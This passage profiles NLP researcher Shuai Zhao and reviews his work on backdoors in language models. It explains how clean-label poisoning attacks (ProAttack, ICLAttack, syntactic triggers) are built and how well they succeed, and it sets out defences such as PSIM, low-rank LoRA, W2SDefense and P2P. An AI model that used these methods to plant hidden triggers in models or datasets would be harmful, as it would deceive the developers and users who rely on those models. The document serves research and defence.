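# Shuai Zhao and his research on backdoors in language models

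## Education, career and the move from summarisation to security

Shuai Zhao is a postdoctoral researcher at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore. He works in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. His first papers, from 2020 onwards, were about getting models to write good summaries of Chinese text. Since 2024 his main subject has been backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a language model and later sets off with a chosen signal.

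### What a backdoor is

Suppose a film website trains a model to classify reviews as positive or negative. An attacker who can slip examples into the training data wants the model to label any review containing the phrase "as it happens" as positive. The attacker adds a few hundred reviews that contain the phrase and are labelled "positive", and the model learns to associate the phrase with that label. Tampering with the training data in this way is called data poisoning. The phrase is the trigger, and the learned association is the backdoor. The model still classifies reviews without the phrase normally, so the website's owner has no reason to suspect anything.

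The crude way to get those positive labels is to add the phrase to hostile reviews and relabel them as positive. The model learns the connection easily because nothing else in the text explains the label, but anyone who looks through the data will find hostile reviews labelled positive. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the phrase only to reviews that are already positive, so every label is correct. In *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2023) identify wrong labels and unnatural wording as the two weaknesses that make backdoors in text easy to detect. They credit the first clean-label attack on text to Gan and colleagues in 2022, about a year before Zhao took up the idea.

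Researchers score an attack with two numbers, attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy (CA). To measure ASR, a tester adds the trigger to, for example, 100 negative reviews. If the model classifies 97 of them as positive, the ASR is 97%. The tester uses negative reviews because even a model with no backdoor would classify most positive ones as positive. CA is the share of ordinary reviews, without the trigger, that the model classifies correctly, so 920 out of 1,000 gives a CA of 92%. Researchers compare this with the accuracy of a model trained on untampered data. If that model scores 92.5%, the backdoor has lowered accuracy by half a point, which people are unlikely to notice.

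### Degrees and posts

Zhao received his PhD in 2024 from Jinan University in Guangzhou, where Weiqi Luo and Jinming Wen advised him. During the doctorate, he also spent one year at NTU as a visiting student and six months there as a research assistant, according to his homepage. He gives no dates for these stays and no title for his thesis. He is now a postdoctoral researcher in NTU's College of Computing and Data Science under Anh Tuan Luu, who is listed on some papers as Luu Anh Tuan.

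The affiliations on his papers narrow the dates a little. His first backdoor paper, posted in May 2023, lists him at both Jinan and NTU, with an email address of the kind NTU issues to students. By June 2024, when *A Survey of Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia et al., 2024) appeared, he listed only NTU, with a staff address. That would fit either the research assistantship or the start of the postdoctoral post.

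In May 2026, Zhao's homepage still listed him as a postdoctoral researcher and had no announcement of a professorship. Its latest news item was a year old by then, so the page may be out of date, and his position at the end of 2026 is unconfirmed.

Zhao's education and work before Jinan are less clear. A paper on Chinese summaries (Zhao, You and colleagues, 2022) lists him at both Jinan University and the Beijing Institute of Graphic Communication, and lists his four co-authors at the Beijing institute only. One of them, Fucheng You, had already led a paper with Zhao in 2020. Zhao may have taken a master's degree in Beijing under You before moving to Guangzhou for his doctorate, but this is a guess. His homepage mentions no degree before the PhD, and the Beijing affiliation could also reflect a research post.

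### Other people called Shuai Zhao

Several published researchers share his name, and some indexes treat them as one person. The safest way to identify him is by his ORCID, 0000-0001-5174-5182, a permanent number that belongs to one researcher. His bibliography on csauthors.net links that number to Jinan and NTU and has 24 entries from 2020 to 2025. The ACL Anthology, the main archive of conference papers in the field, gives him a separate page whose URL ends in the last digits of the same ORCID.

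The *shuai zhao* page in an author index at the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar lists his three best-known conference papers on backdoors alongside work going back to 2018, two years before the earliest entry under his ORCID. Anyone who counted his papers from that page would probably credit him with somebody else's work.

One of Zhao's co-authors is also hard to identify by name. A Man Hu at the Beijing Institute of Graphic Communication worked with him on the 2022 summarisation paper. A Man Hu at the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute is the first author of *DUP*, a later paper on backdoor defence by Hu, Ding and colleagues, including Zhao. They may well be the same person, in which case a Beijing collaborator followed Zhao into security research, but a shared name is weak evidence, as Zhao's own case shows.

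### Teaching BERT to read Chinese phrases

The early papers deal mostly with abstractive summarisation, in which a model writes new sentences instead of copying the important ones. You, Zhao and Chen (2020), in *A Topic Information Fusion and Semantic Relevance for Text Summarization*, judged that such systems still fell far short of what people wanted. *Leveraging Pre-Trained Language Model for Summary Generation on Short Text* (2020) addressed a narrower problem. BERT, the language model Google released in 2018, had done well at summarising in general but poorly on short Chinese texts.

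By 2022 Zhao and his Beijing colleagues had identified a weakness in how BERT handles Chinese. It splits text into single characters, which often do not carry the meaning of the words they belong to. The word for "train", for example, is written with the character for "fire" followed by the one for "vehicle". A model that processes text one character at a time has to infer that the pair does not refer to fire.

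Zhao and colleagues' remedy was average pooling. BERT represents each character as a vector, or list of numbers. An average-pooling layer slides a window along the text and takes the mean of the vectors inside it. With a window of two characters, the vectors for "fire" and "vehicle" become (e₁ + e₂)/2, a single vector that combines information from both. The researchers tested this on two standard collections of Chinese texts with summaries, LCSTS and NLPCC2017. The summaries improved, but the best window size differed between the two collections. This is to be expected, because a fixed window doesn't follow phrase boundaries and can average the end of one word with the start of the next.

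In *AP-BERT*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) applied the same layer to summarisation and three other Chinese tasks: classifying texts, picking out names, and answering questions about a passage. They reported gains on all four and argued that the method would also suit other pre-trained models.

### Sparse outputs and radiology reports

Jinming Wen, one of Zhao's two advisers at Jinan, co-wrote two papers that appeared online on 20 September 2022. Both are about how a model is trained and how it selects words, and have little to do with Chinese characters.

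In *A Step-by-Step Gradient Penalty with Similarity Calculation for Text Summary Generation* (2022), Zhao, Li and colleagues worked on the stability of summarisation models. A gradient penalty keeps a model from memorising its training examples by penalising sharp changes in its output when its input changes slightly. The usual version calculates gradients twice, which slows training, and has a "disturbance factor" that researchers must tune by trial and error. Zhao and his co-authors applied the penalty step by step to save time, and set the disturbance factor from the similarity between the model's summary and the reference summary. They tested the method on four datasets, including one they had made. On CSL, one of the other three, it beat the baseline by more than 2.4 points on ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two summaries share.

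The other paper concerned softmax, the function that most language models use to turn scores into probabilities. At each step the model gives every word i in its vocabulary a score zᵢ, and softmax sets that word's probability to exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all words j. Because an exponential is never zero, even words that would be absurd in context get some probability. The combined probability of tens of thousands of such words can matter, even though each one's is negligible.

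Engineers usually exclude unlikely words when the model generates text, not when it trains. Nucleus sampling, for instance, keeps only the smallest group of likely words whose probabilities add up to a threshold, such as 0.9. Martins, Marinho and Martins (2020) objected in *Sparse Text Generation* that the model then trains with one distribution and generates text with another. For both stages, they used entmax, a function that can give a word a probability of exactly zero. Zhao, Liang and colleagues (2023) proposed a simpler alternative, T-softmax, in *Sparsing and Smoothing for the seq2seq Models*. It cuts off the unreliable tail of the distribution and adds a temperature, a number that controls how even the remaining probabilities are. T-softmax beat softmax in all their experiments, which covered summarisation, question answering and mathematical word problems, and ran no slower.

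In June 2023, Zhao and his co-authors published Nucleusmax, another sparse replacement for softmax, which they designed for summarising Chinese radiology reports. The name recalls nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most likely words whose probabilities together reach a threshold. For example, if four words have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.07 and 0.03 and the threshold is 0.9, the first two are kept and the other two drop to zero. The remaining probabilities are then rescaled to 0.67 and 0.33 so that they add up to one. Removing unlikely words makes sense in radiology because one implausible word can make the summary of a clear scan report a disease.

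### The turn to backdoors

The change of subject is easy to see in the 24 entries on csauthors.net, sorted here by title.

| Year | Summaries, BERT and sparse outputs | Backdoors | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2022 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2024 | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| 2025 (incomplete) | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The 2024 count is slightly too high because it includes one attack twice, as a preprint and as a conference paper. Even so, in about eighteen months he went from publishing nothing on security to publishing mostly on it.

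Zhao gives no reason for this on his homepage. Any explanation is therefore an inference from dates, co-authors and citations.

Zhao probably took up security research at NTU. His first backdoor paper, which introduced an attack called ProAttack, carries his NTU affiliation and has Luu as a co-author. Its opening paragraph cites two 2022 papers that Luu co-wrote, one on generating summaries and one on adversarial attacks, in which an attacker alters an input to fool a model that is already trained. Luu had therefore worked on both summarisation and security before ProAttack. A student who arrived at NTU with a record in summarisation would have had an obvious reason to work with him, and could easily have moved from there to security.

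Zhao's research subject changed as his collaborators did. With You's group in Beijing, he worked on topics and phrases. Once Wen was a co-author, he worked on gradient penalties and sparse outputs. He began working on backdoors when he collaborated with Luu.

The author list suggests other possible explanations, though. Jie Fu of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, the corresponding author of the ProAttack paper, or Junbo Zhao of Zhejiang University, a co-author, could have suggested the topic. Wen was the second author, so Shuai Zhao was still working with his Jinan adviser when he changed subject. The timing may have mattered more than any one person. The paper begins with ChatGPT, LLaMA and GPT-4, all released in the previous six months or so, and many people in the field were rethinking their plans that spring.

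The move to security was also a smaller technical jump than the papers' titles suggest. For the main experiments in the ProAttack paper, he fine-tuned BERT (trained an existing model further for a particular task) and measured how well it classified texts. He had been fine-tuning BERT for years and had already tested average pooling on classification. Like the gradient penalty, adversarial training, a common defence in security, trains a model to stay stable when someone disturbs its input. The first reference in the AP-BERT paper is a study of adversarial training. He already had most of the tools for the move, though this doesn't show that he was planning it.

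Zhao's work on summarisation overlapped with his work on security. In May 2023, the month of the ProAttack preprint, he also had a paper accepted by the journal that published Nucleusmax. His homepage still lists summary generation and radiology report summarisation among his research interests, with backdoor attacks first.

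## Attacks that use prompts and examples as triggers

Zhao's first attack, ProAttack, appeared at EMNLP 2023, a major natural language processing conference. It uses the prompt, an ordinary part of a language model's input, as its trigger. His second attack, ICLAttack, appeared at EMNLP 2024 and doesn't require tampering with training data.

### ProAttack

A prompt is text that tells a model what to do with an input. In the kind of training ProAttack targets, a developer might put the same short question in front of every film review and leave a blank for the model to fill. The attack depends on the fact that several wordings of the question would work equally well.

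Suppose an attacker wants a model to classify negative reviews as positive. They put prompt A before some of the positive training reviews and prompt B before all the other reviews, including the remaining positive ones. In the notation of Zhao and colleagues, m of the n training examples become (PE(x, prompt_p), y_b) and the other n − m become (PE(x, prompt_c), y), where PE adds a prompt and y_b is the target class. The m poisoned examples already belong to y_b, so the attacker doesn't change any labels. Because prompt A appears only with positive reviews, the model learns to associate it with the positive class. It then classifies a negative review as positive when prompt A comes before it.

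This removes both weaknesses that Zhao had identified in earlier attacks, odd wording and wrong labels. Every text in this kind of training needs a prompt, so prompt A doesn't look out of place. Someone reading the examples one by one would find nothing wrong, and would have to compare prompts across classes to notice that prompt A never appears with a negative review.

The main experiments used BERT and three datasets: SST-2 (positive and negative film reviews), OLID (offensive and inoffensive tweets) and AG's News (news items on four topics). The table gives the results for BERT-base, the smaller version, as percentages. Triggerless is the 2022 clean-label attack by Gan and colleagues.

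| Dataset | Accuracy with no backdoor | ProAttack CA | ProAttack ASR | Triggerless CA | Triggerless ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.79 | 91.68 | 100 | 89.7 | 98.0 |
| OLID | 84.02 | 84.49 | 100 | 83.1 | 99.0 |
| AG's News | 93.72 | 93.55 | 99.54 | 92.5 | 92.8 |

ProAttack's lead in attack success rate is large only on AG's News. BadNet, a much cruder attack, also reached 100% on all three datasets, but it inserts rare words and changes labels. ProAttack's main advance is that it matches the success of such attacks without doing either.

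The attack needs a lot of poisoned data. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) reports that clean-label attacks often need up to ten times as many poisoned examples as attacks that change labels. Zhao and colleagues poisoned 1,000 of the 6,920 training examples in SST-2, or about 14%, and 7% of those in AG's News. The attacker must also choose the prompts for the clean examples, and someone has to use prompt A once the model is running. A stranger who slips a few reviews into a public collection therefore couldn't carry out the attack. It would suit someone who publishes a dataset with the prompts already in place, and Zhao points to shared prompt templates as the likely route.

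The researchers also tried ProAttack with very little training data, usually 16 examples per class. ASR was above 90% in 19 of the 20 combinations of four models and five datasets. As few as six poisoned examples were enough in some cases, as Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples* reports, but the whole training set for SST-2 was 32 examples, so six is almost a fifth of it.

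These small-data results are weaker than they look, partly because Zhao and colleagues picked the number of poisoned examples that worked best for each combination of model and dataset. With RoBERTa on OLID, ASR was 34% with six poisoned examples and 91% with ten, and they reported the 91% in their main results. The backdoor also became easier to notice on SST-2, where all four models lost between 7 and 14 points of accuracy compared with clean models trained with prompts. On COLA, a test of grammar, three of the four models gained accuracy.

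The paper's claim that ProAttack evades defences is too strong, because the researchers tested it against only two. ONION deletes words that make a sentence improbable, and SCPD rewrites each input in a fixed sentence structure.

| Dataset (BERT-base) | ASR, no defence | ASR with ONION | ASR with SCPD | CA with SCPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 100 | 75.00 | 41.23 | 75.45 |
| OLID | 100 | 97.48 | 98.91 | 74.01 |
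| AG's News | 99.54 | 97.20 | 38.80 | 78.39 |

ONION did little, as expected against a trigger made of normal words. SCPD stopped more than half of the attacks on two datasets. Some of the remaining attacks counted as successes were probably ordinary errors, since the model now misclassified about a quarter of its inputs. But SCPD also lowered accuracy by 15 points or more, which few people would accept to remove a backdoor they only suspect.

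A longer journal version of the study, published in 2025, applied ProAttack to summarising radiology reports, a task Zhao had worked on before. According to NTU's *Sneakier way to induce AI models into giving wrong answers* (2025), the poisoned model wrongly answered that no treatment was needed 78% to 81% of the time when the prompt contained the trigger. Help Net Security reports that the summaries otherwise scored close to those of clean models. This is the best evidence that ProAttack can work outside classification, although an attack designed to produce one fixed, short answer is still close to classification.

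### ICLAttack

ProAttack, like most backdoor attacks of its time, requires training a model on poisoned data. This became less practical with large models, because training them is expensive and many users never do it. Those users instead rely on in-context learning, where they put a few solved examples and a new case into the input, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its parameters.

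In *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024) moved the poison into those examples. The input to a classifier of this kind consists of an optional instruction, k examples with their labels, and the user's query. The model scores each possible label and returns the one with the highest score. ICLAttack comes in two versions:

- In the poisoned-examples version, the attacker adds a trigger sentence to some examples of the target class. A query that contains the same sentence then gets the target label.
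- In the poisoned-prompts version, the attacker leaves the texts alone and changes the words that connect a text to its label, in some of the target-class examples and around the query. The user's own text can be perfectly ordinary.

All the example labels remain correct in both versions. The researchers poisoned four to six of the roughly ten to twelve examples in each input.

They tested 15 models, from 1.3 billion to 180 billion parameters, on the same three datasets as before. On OPT, a family of models from Meta, the average ASR was 95.0%. With poisoned prompts, OPT-13B reached an ASR of 100% on SST-2, while its CA fell from 92.04% to 90.17%. As a control, the researchers put the trigger in the query but left the examples clean. ASR on the three smallest OPT models was then between 1% and 3%, so the attack's success depended on the poisoned examples.

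The OLID results deserve less weight. About 72% of the tweets in OLID's test set are inoffensive, so a model that called every tweet inoffensive would be about 72% accurate. The smaller OPT models scored 72% to 74% without any attack, and "not offensive" was the attacker's target label. Some of the 100% success rates on OLID may therefore reflect models that labeled nearly every tweet inoffensive. The overall result holds without OLID, since the average success rate on SST-2 and AG's News for the five OPT models up to 30 billion parameters is still about 94.6%.

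Model size gave only limited protection. On SST-2, the attack using poisoned prompts succeeded 99% of the time on Falcon-7B, 93% on Falcon-40B and 81% on Falcon-180B. The attack using poisoned examples still succeeded 98% of the time on OPT-66B.

The attack's success depended on the trigger's position. On OPT-6.7B, Zhao and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 99.78% with the trigger at the end of each text, 36.19% with it at the start and 19.80% with it in random positions. A trigger at the end is right next to the label, which may make the pattern easier to copy. An attacker who cannot control the position would succeed far less often than in the main results.

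#### Who controls the examples?

Zhao and colleagues assume that the attacker can build the examples and that users can only submit queries. They call this realistic and describe a spam filter run by an outside company, where somebody secretly tampers with the examples.

A backdoor is more useful to someone who only supplies the examples than to the company that runs the filter, which can already let any message through. A spammer could publish a helpful-looking set of examples, wait for a company to copy it, and then add the trigger to their own messages. The company could check every label and find them all correct.

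Only the poisoned-examples version fits this scenario well. The poisoned-prompts version also changes the words around the user's query, so the attacker needs control of the whole template. The paper describes this version as closer to real applications because it leaves users' text alone. But once the template is in use, the attack applies to every query, whether or not the user's text contains a trigger. That would make it harder to hide in continuous use, since people would soon notice a spam filter that passed everything.

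Zhao and colleagues also tried the attack on GPT-4, using LCSTS, the collection of Chinese summaries that Zhao had worked with as a student. They report a 92.67% ASR, with somewhat worse summaries. However, this test used biased instructions and changed the labels of the examples. It shows that someone who controls GPT-4's input could steer its summaries, but it provides little evidence about the clean-label attack, the paper's main subject.

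### Sentence structure as a trigger in Chinese

Zhao is the last author of *Syntactic paraphrase-based synthetic data generation for backdoor attacks against Chinese language models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which studies backdoors in Chinese, the language of his early work. The study addresses a weakness of existing attacks on Chinese models, which alter individual characters and are easy to detect. Hu, Yang and colleagues had a large language model paraphrase ordinary sentences into a chosen grammatical structure, which served as the trigger. The attack succeeded almost 100% of the time across three kinds of task, which is comparable to earlier attacks, but it was better concealed. The poisoned sentences were more natural by a statistical measure, contained fewer grammatical errors than those from character-level attacks, and withstood two defences. *Information Fusion* published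 the study online in June 2025.

### What other researchers found

Other researchers have tested ICLAttack more than ProAttack, and their results for it are much less favourable than Zhao's. In *ICLShield*, Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025) ran it on SST-2 with several of the original models and some newer ones. The figures below are ASRs for the poisoned-examples version.

| Model | Zhao and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
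|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 99.78 | 99.78 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 96.81 | 92.19 |
| GPT-J-6B | 98.35 | 71.73 |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 97.91 | 33.66 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | not tested | 93.26 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | not tested | 47.63 |
| GPT-3.5 | not tested | 6.86 |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 7.16 |

In the first row, both the ASR and the CA for three models match Zhao's to two decimal places. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Ren's team may have rerun the same inputs, which can give identical answers, or reused the published figures. Where the numbers differ, the gap can be very large, as with GPT-Neo-2.7B. The choice of examples could explain this, since Zhao's team lists the attack's dependence on them as a limitation.

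The last two rows matter most. An attack that succeeds 7% of the time on GPT-4o is barely a threat to it, and some of those successes will be ordinary errors. Model size alone can't explain the drop, because Ren's team measured a 100% success rate on OPT-66B. Newer training methods are a more likely cause, but nobody in these studies tested their effect separately.

Ren and colleagues also proposed an explanation for the attack, in which a model reading poisoned examples picks up two patterns, the real task and the attacker's rule. Let r be the weight of the task divided by the weight of the rule. Under their assumptions, the attack succeeds with probability at most 1/(r + 1). This limit is 50% if the two have equal weight and 10% if the task has nine times the weight of the rule. Each clean example multiplies r by a factor of at least one, so adding clean examples should weaken the attack.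 On LLaMA-2-7B, carefully chosen extra examples did weaken it, cutting the ASR from 93% to 33%.

The theory fits ICLAttack less well than that result suggests. ICLAttack uses only poisoned examples with correct labels, and it works on many models. But these examples fit both the real task and the attacker's rule, so by the formula they should hardly change r.

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) ran a second test of ICLAttack in *ELBA-Bench*, a comparison of 12 attacks. Its ASR in classification ranged from about 9% to 74% on chat versions of LLaMA-2. Even the middle of that range may overstate the attack's effect. Zhao's team counts only inputs that do not already belong to the target class, whereas Liu and colleagues define ASR as the share of poisoned inputs that end up in that class and mention no such exclusion. If they excluded nothing and the classes were balanced, a model that ignored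 the trigger would score about 50% on SST-2 and 25% on AG's News. ICLAttack scored lower than that on the 7-billion-parameter model, at 43.5% and 22.5%. If they did exclude those inputs, the attack had a real but modest effect.

In question answering, where chance should matter much less, ICLAttack succeeded 67% to 72% of the time on the smaller LLaMA-2 model and 12% to 15% on GPT-4. It was therefore weak against stronger models in both outside studies. However, the studies are not independent of each other, because Siyuan Liang, Aishan Liu and Dacheng Tao co-wrote both. Ren's team also works at NTU, Zhao's university.

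Better models are not safe from all attacks that use poisoned examples. BadChain, an attack by another group, plants a false step in worked examples of reasoning, which can mislead a model only if it can follow the reasoning. When Ren and colleagues ran BadChain on school mathematics problems, it produced the attacker's chosen answer 8% of the time on LLaMA-2-7B and 69% on LLaMA-3-8B.

Another limit is the heavy reliance on classification, where the attacker only has to push the model from one label to another. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared tasks directly in *BackdoorLLM*, using five attacks that poison training data. On LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the attacks changed the sentiment label 96% of the time on average, but slanted the sentiment of freely written text only 33% of the time. They did not test ICLAttack, but Ren and colleagues found a similar weakness when they used it to slant free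 text on four older models, where it succeeded between 5.5% and 36% of the time.

Neither benchmark includes ProAttack, and Zhao's later defence paper, *P2P* (2025), includes it only as one of six attacks to defend against. The evidence for ProAttack's near-perfect scores therefore comes mainly from his own group's experiments, most of them on BERT and other models from 2018 to 2021. The newest model in the outside tests of ICLAttack is GPT-4o, from 2024.

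## Defences and the effect of limited fine-tuning

Zhao's first experiments with ProAttack used BERT, which is small enough for a researcher to retrain every parameter. Few people have the computing resources to do that with a model of several billion parameters, so most use parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), which changes only a small set of them. Zhao and his co-authors have published four main defences since 2024. Throughout this work, they examine whether changing so few parameters keeps a backdoor out or leaves an existing one in place.

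Limited fine-tuning can help or hinder defence against a backdoor, depending on where the backdoor starts. If someone downloads a model that already contains one and fine-tunes it on clean data, making only small changes may leave the backdoor intact. If someone fine-tunes a clean model on poisoned data, small changes may help, because the model has less capacity to learn the attacker's rule.

### How LoRA works

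The best-known PEFT method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A language model consists largely of big matrices of numbers. LoRA leaves each matrix W as it is and adds a correction, the product of two thin matrices B and A:

W′ = W + BA

Training changes only B and A. If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. LoRA therefore trains r(d + k) numbers instead of d × k. The user chooses r, which is called the rank.

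The term "parameter-efficient" covers a wide range of training sizes. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers (0.8%) at rank 16 and 4.2 million (25%) at rank 512.

Prompt-tuning and P-tuning, two other PEFT methods, train a few extra vectors that the model reads along with its input.

### PSIM: catching poisoned inputs by their confidence

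In *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) took models that already had a backdoor, fine-tuned them on clean data and measured how often the trigger still worked (the attack success rate, or ASR). The table shows some of the ASRs on SST-2, a dataset of film reviews, when the attacker had poisoned the model with a different set of film reviews. The last column shows the ASRs with their defence, PSIM, added.

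| Model and trigger | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | LoRA with PSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, rare word | 77.63 | 99.70 | 7.92 |
| BERT, fixed sentence | 68.24 | 100 | 17.82 |
| RoBERTa, rare word | 13.75 | 99.74 | 0 |
| LLaMA, rare word | 33.66 | 100 | 0 |
| LLaMA, fixed sentence | 14.19 | 100 | 0 |
| LLaMA, sentence structure | 47.19 | 70.85 | 29.04 |

LoRA fine-tuning had almost no effect on most of these backdoors. Full fine-tuning weakened them more but fell far short of removing them, especially on BERT. It was even less effective when the attacker had used the same dataset as the user. In that case, the fixed-sentence trigger still worked 99.67% of the time on LLaMA after full fine-tuning.

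PSIM, short for Poisoned Sample Identification Module, uses the backdoor's persistence. The defender copies the poisoned model and trains the copy on clean reviews with randomly assigned labels. Because these labels are useless for learning sentiment, the copy's confidence on ordinary reviews drops, to near 50% when there are two classes. But the clean reviews don't contain the trigger, so this training doesn't contradict the attacker's rule, and the copy still assigns the attacker's label with high confidence to reviews that contain the trigger.

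The defender runs every input through the copy first. If the copy's confidence is above a threshold, the system rejects the input as poisoned. Otherwise it passes the input to the working model. Zhao and colleagues got the best overall results with a threshold of 0.7, which they set by hand.

This explains why PSIM did worst against the sentence-structure trigger. A rare string such as "mn" almost never appears in a clean review, but a grammatical structure may. When it does, the random labels weaken its link to the attacker's label. When the attacker had the user's own dataset, this trigger still worked 55% of the time on LLaMA fine-tuned with LoRA and defended by PSIM.

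PEFT matters less to PSIM than the paper suggests. In a test on BERT, Zhao and colleagues also trained the copy with full fine-tuning, which ought to make it forget the trigger. That version caught more poisoned inputs than the standard one, reducing the ASR to 3.63% rather than 7.92%, but it lowered accuracy by another 1.4 points. PSIM works only if the backdoor survives training, and on BERT it usually survives full fine-tuning too.

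The method works only for classification because it needs a fixed list of labels to shuffle and a single confidence score that should be low for clean inputs. A model writing a summary has no such labels. It chooses many words in sequence, and it can be very confident about many of them even when the input is clean.

*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) reports that LoRA usually leaves backdoors of this kind with an ASR near 100%, which is the problem PSIM addresses. At least five of its LoRA results on SST-2 match Zhao's to two decimal places in both accuracy and ASR. The paper probably reused his figures or his poisoned models, so those five results add little independent support. LoRA did about as badly on the two other datasets it covers.

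### LoRA as a defence

In 2026, Help Net Security covered a defence for people who have to train on data they don't trust, which is to use LoRA with a low rank. The reasoning is that if LoRA changes a model too little to remove a backdoor, it may also change it too little to learn one. The study described in the coverage matches *Clean-label backdoor attack and defense*, the longer journal version of the ProAttack work, which NTU identifies as a paper in *Expert Systems with Applications*.

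Neither article gives attack success rates for the defence, but Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) measured the same effect in a related experiment. In *Breaking PEFT Limitations*, they trained OPT on poisoned film reviews. ProAttack succeeded 99.89% of the time with full fine-tuning and 37.84% with LoRA. For BadNet, the rare-word attack, the rate fell from 99.23% to 15.51%.

Their explanation depends on the labels being correct, because the model can then predict a poisoned review's label without the trigger. They argue that a model under pressure to keep only useful information will drop the trigger, and that this pressure is greater when few parameters can change. The argument predicts the direction of the effect, but not its size. It also applies much less to attacks that change labels, and Help Net Security reports that the defence's performance against these attacks needs further study.

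The same article reports that other PEFT methods gave similar results, and that attacks became more effective again as the rank rose. Both findings fit the idea that the effect depends on the number of trainable parameters. The group also showed in 2024 that an attacker who controls the training can get around this limit by using a small poisoned model as the teacher for a larger one.

This defence has the best outside support of the four. In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested LoRA at ranks from 4 to 512. They found that it resisted backdoors better than full fine-tuning, and that resistance fell as the rank rose. But LoRA was more vulnerable than full fine-tuning to attacks that aim only to make the model perform worse. On SST-2, accuracy under such an attack dropped sharply below a rank of about 16.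 Lowering the rank to keep backdoors out may therefore make the model more vulnerable to these other attacks.

### W2SDefense: a small clean teacher

A low rank does not help someone whose model already had a backdoor when they received it. PSIM can block the poisoned inputs, but it leaves the backdoor in the model. In *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried to remove it.

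Their method, W2SDefense, uses a small clean model as a teacher. In the main experiments this was BERT, with 110 million parameters, which they fully fine-tuned on clean data. The student was a poisoned model with seven or eight billion parameters, which they trained with LoRA on the same data. The training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

L = α·L_CE + β·L_KD + γ·L_FA

- L_CE, the cross-entropy loss, is small when the student gives the correct label. It keeps the model good at its task.
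- L_KD, the distillation loss, measures how far the student's probabilities for the labels are from the teacher's.
- L_FA, the feature alignment loss, is the mean squared distance between the two models' final hidden states, the lists of numbers from which they compute their answers. BERT's list is shorter, so an extra layer converts it to the student's length.

On SST-2 with the rare-word trigger, W2SDefense reduced the ASR from 99.78% to 2.20% on LLaMA-3-8B, from 99.78% to 6.27% on Vicuna-7B and from 92.85% to 7.04% on Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point of that with LoRA alone. With PSIM, the ASR on the same models was 15.18%, 7.59% and 0.66%, lower than with W2SDefense only on Qwen2.5-7B.

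The researchers also removed parts of the objective to see which ones mattered. These are the ASRs for the fixed-sentence trigger on SST-2:

| Losses used | LLaMA-3-8B | Vicuna-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 99.89 | 90.21 | 83.06 |
| Cross-entropy and distillation | 84.27 | 91.20 | 68.54 |
| Cross-entropy and alignment | 5.39 | 5.83 | 32.56 |
| All three | 9.13 | 10.89 | 10.89 |

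Feature alignment accounts for most of the defence's effect. Adding distillation to it made the defence slightly worse on two of the three models. A likely reason is that a poisoned model already classifies clean reviews well, so training it on correct labels, or even on the teacher's probabilities, changes it little, while matching the teacher's hidden states requires much larger internal changes, which remove the backdoor.

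Zhao and colleagues set the LoRA rank at 512 for these experiments and found that raising the rank did not enable LoRA alone to remove the backdoor. The extra capacity of a high rank helps a model learn a backdoor from poisoned data, which repeatedly shows it the trigger, but doesn't help it unlearn the backdoor from clean data, because the trigger never appears there.

W2SDefense also works on tasks other than classification. On summaries of radiology reports, it reduced the ASR on Qwen2.5 from 95.62% to 0.19%, using a smaller model of the same design as its teacher. On mathematical problems, the remaining ASR was about 3%. Its weakest results were on AG's News, where the sentence-structure trigger still worked 37.60% of the time on LLaMA-3 and 46.80% on Vicuna.

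W2SDefense requires clean training data, access to the model's weights and a teacher free of backdoors. A defender who has all this could just use the teacher instead. BERT scores about 93% on SST-2 when trained on clean data, and the large models score about 96%. For a simple classifier, three points of accuracy may not be worth the risk of keeping a poisoned model. The case for W2SDefense is stronger for tasks that a small model does badly, but the small model may also be a less useful teacher for those tasks.

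DUP, the later defence by Hu and colleagues, combines detection of poisoned inputs with unlearning. It is partly a response to the need for extra clean models, which they list among the weaknesses of existing methods.

### P2P: a second, harmless backdoor

P2P (Poison-to-Poison), which Zhao and his co-authors posted in October 2025, again addresses poisoned training data. The developer plants their own trigger to move the model's answers to a new set of labels, instead of looking for the attacker's trigger.

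Suppose a developer is training a classifier in which 0 means negative and 1 means positive. An attacker has poisoned the data so that a hidden trigger makes the classifier output 0.

1. The developer sets aside some of the training examples, 20% to 30% in the paper's experiments, and adds a harmless prompt to each.
2. They relabel these examples, so that 0 becomes 2 and 1 becomes 3. Negative reviews with the prompt now have label 2, and positive ones have label 3.
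3. They train the model on the relabelled examples together with the original data, poison included.
4. Once the model is in use, they add the harmless prompt to every query and accept only 2 or 3 as an answer, reading 2 as negative and 3 as positive.

Suppose a positive review contains the attacker's trigger. The model has learned to associate that trigger with label 0, but the harmless prompt instructs it to choose between 2 and 3. If the defence works, the model outputs 3.

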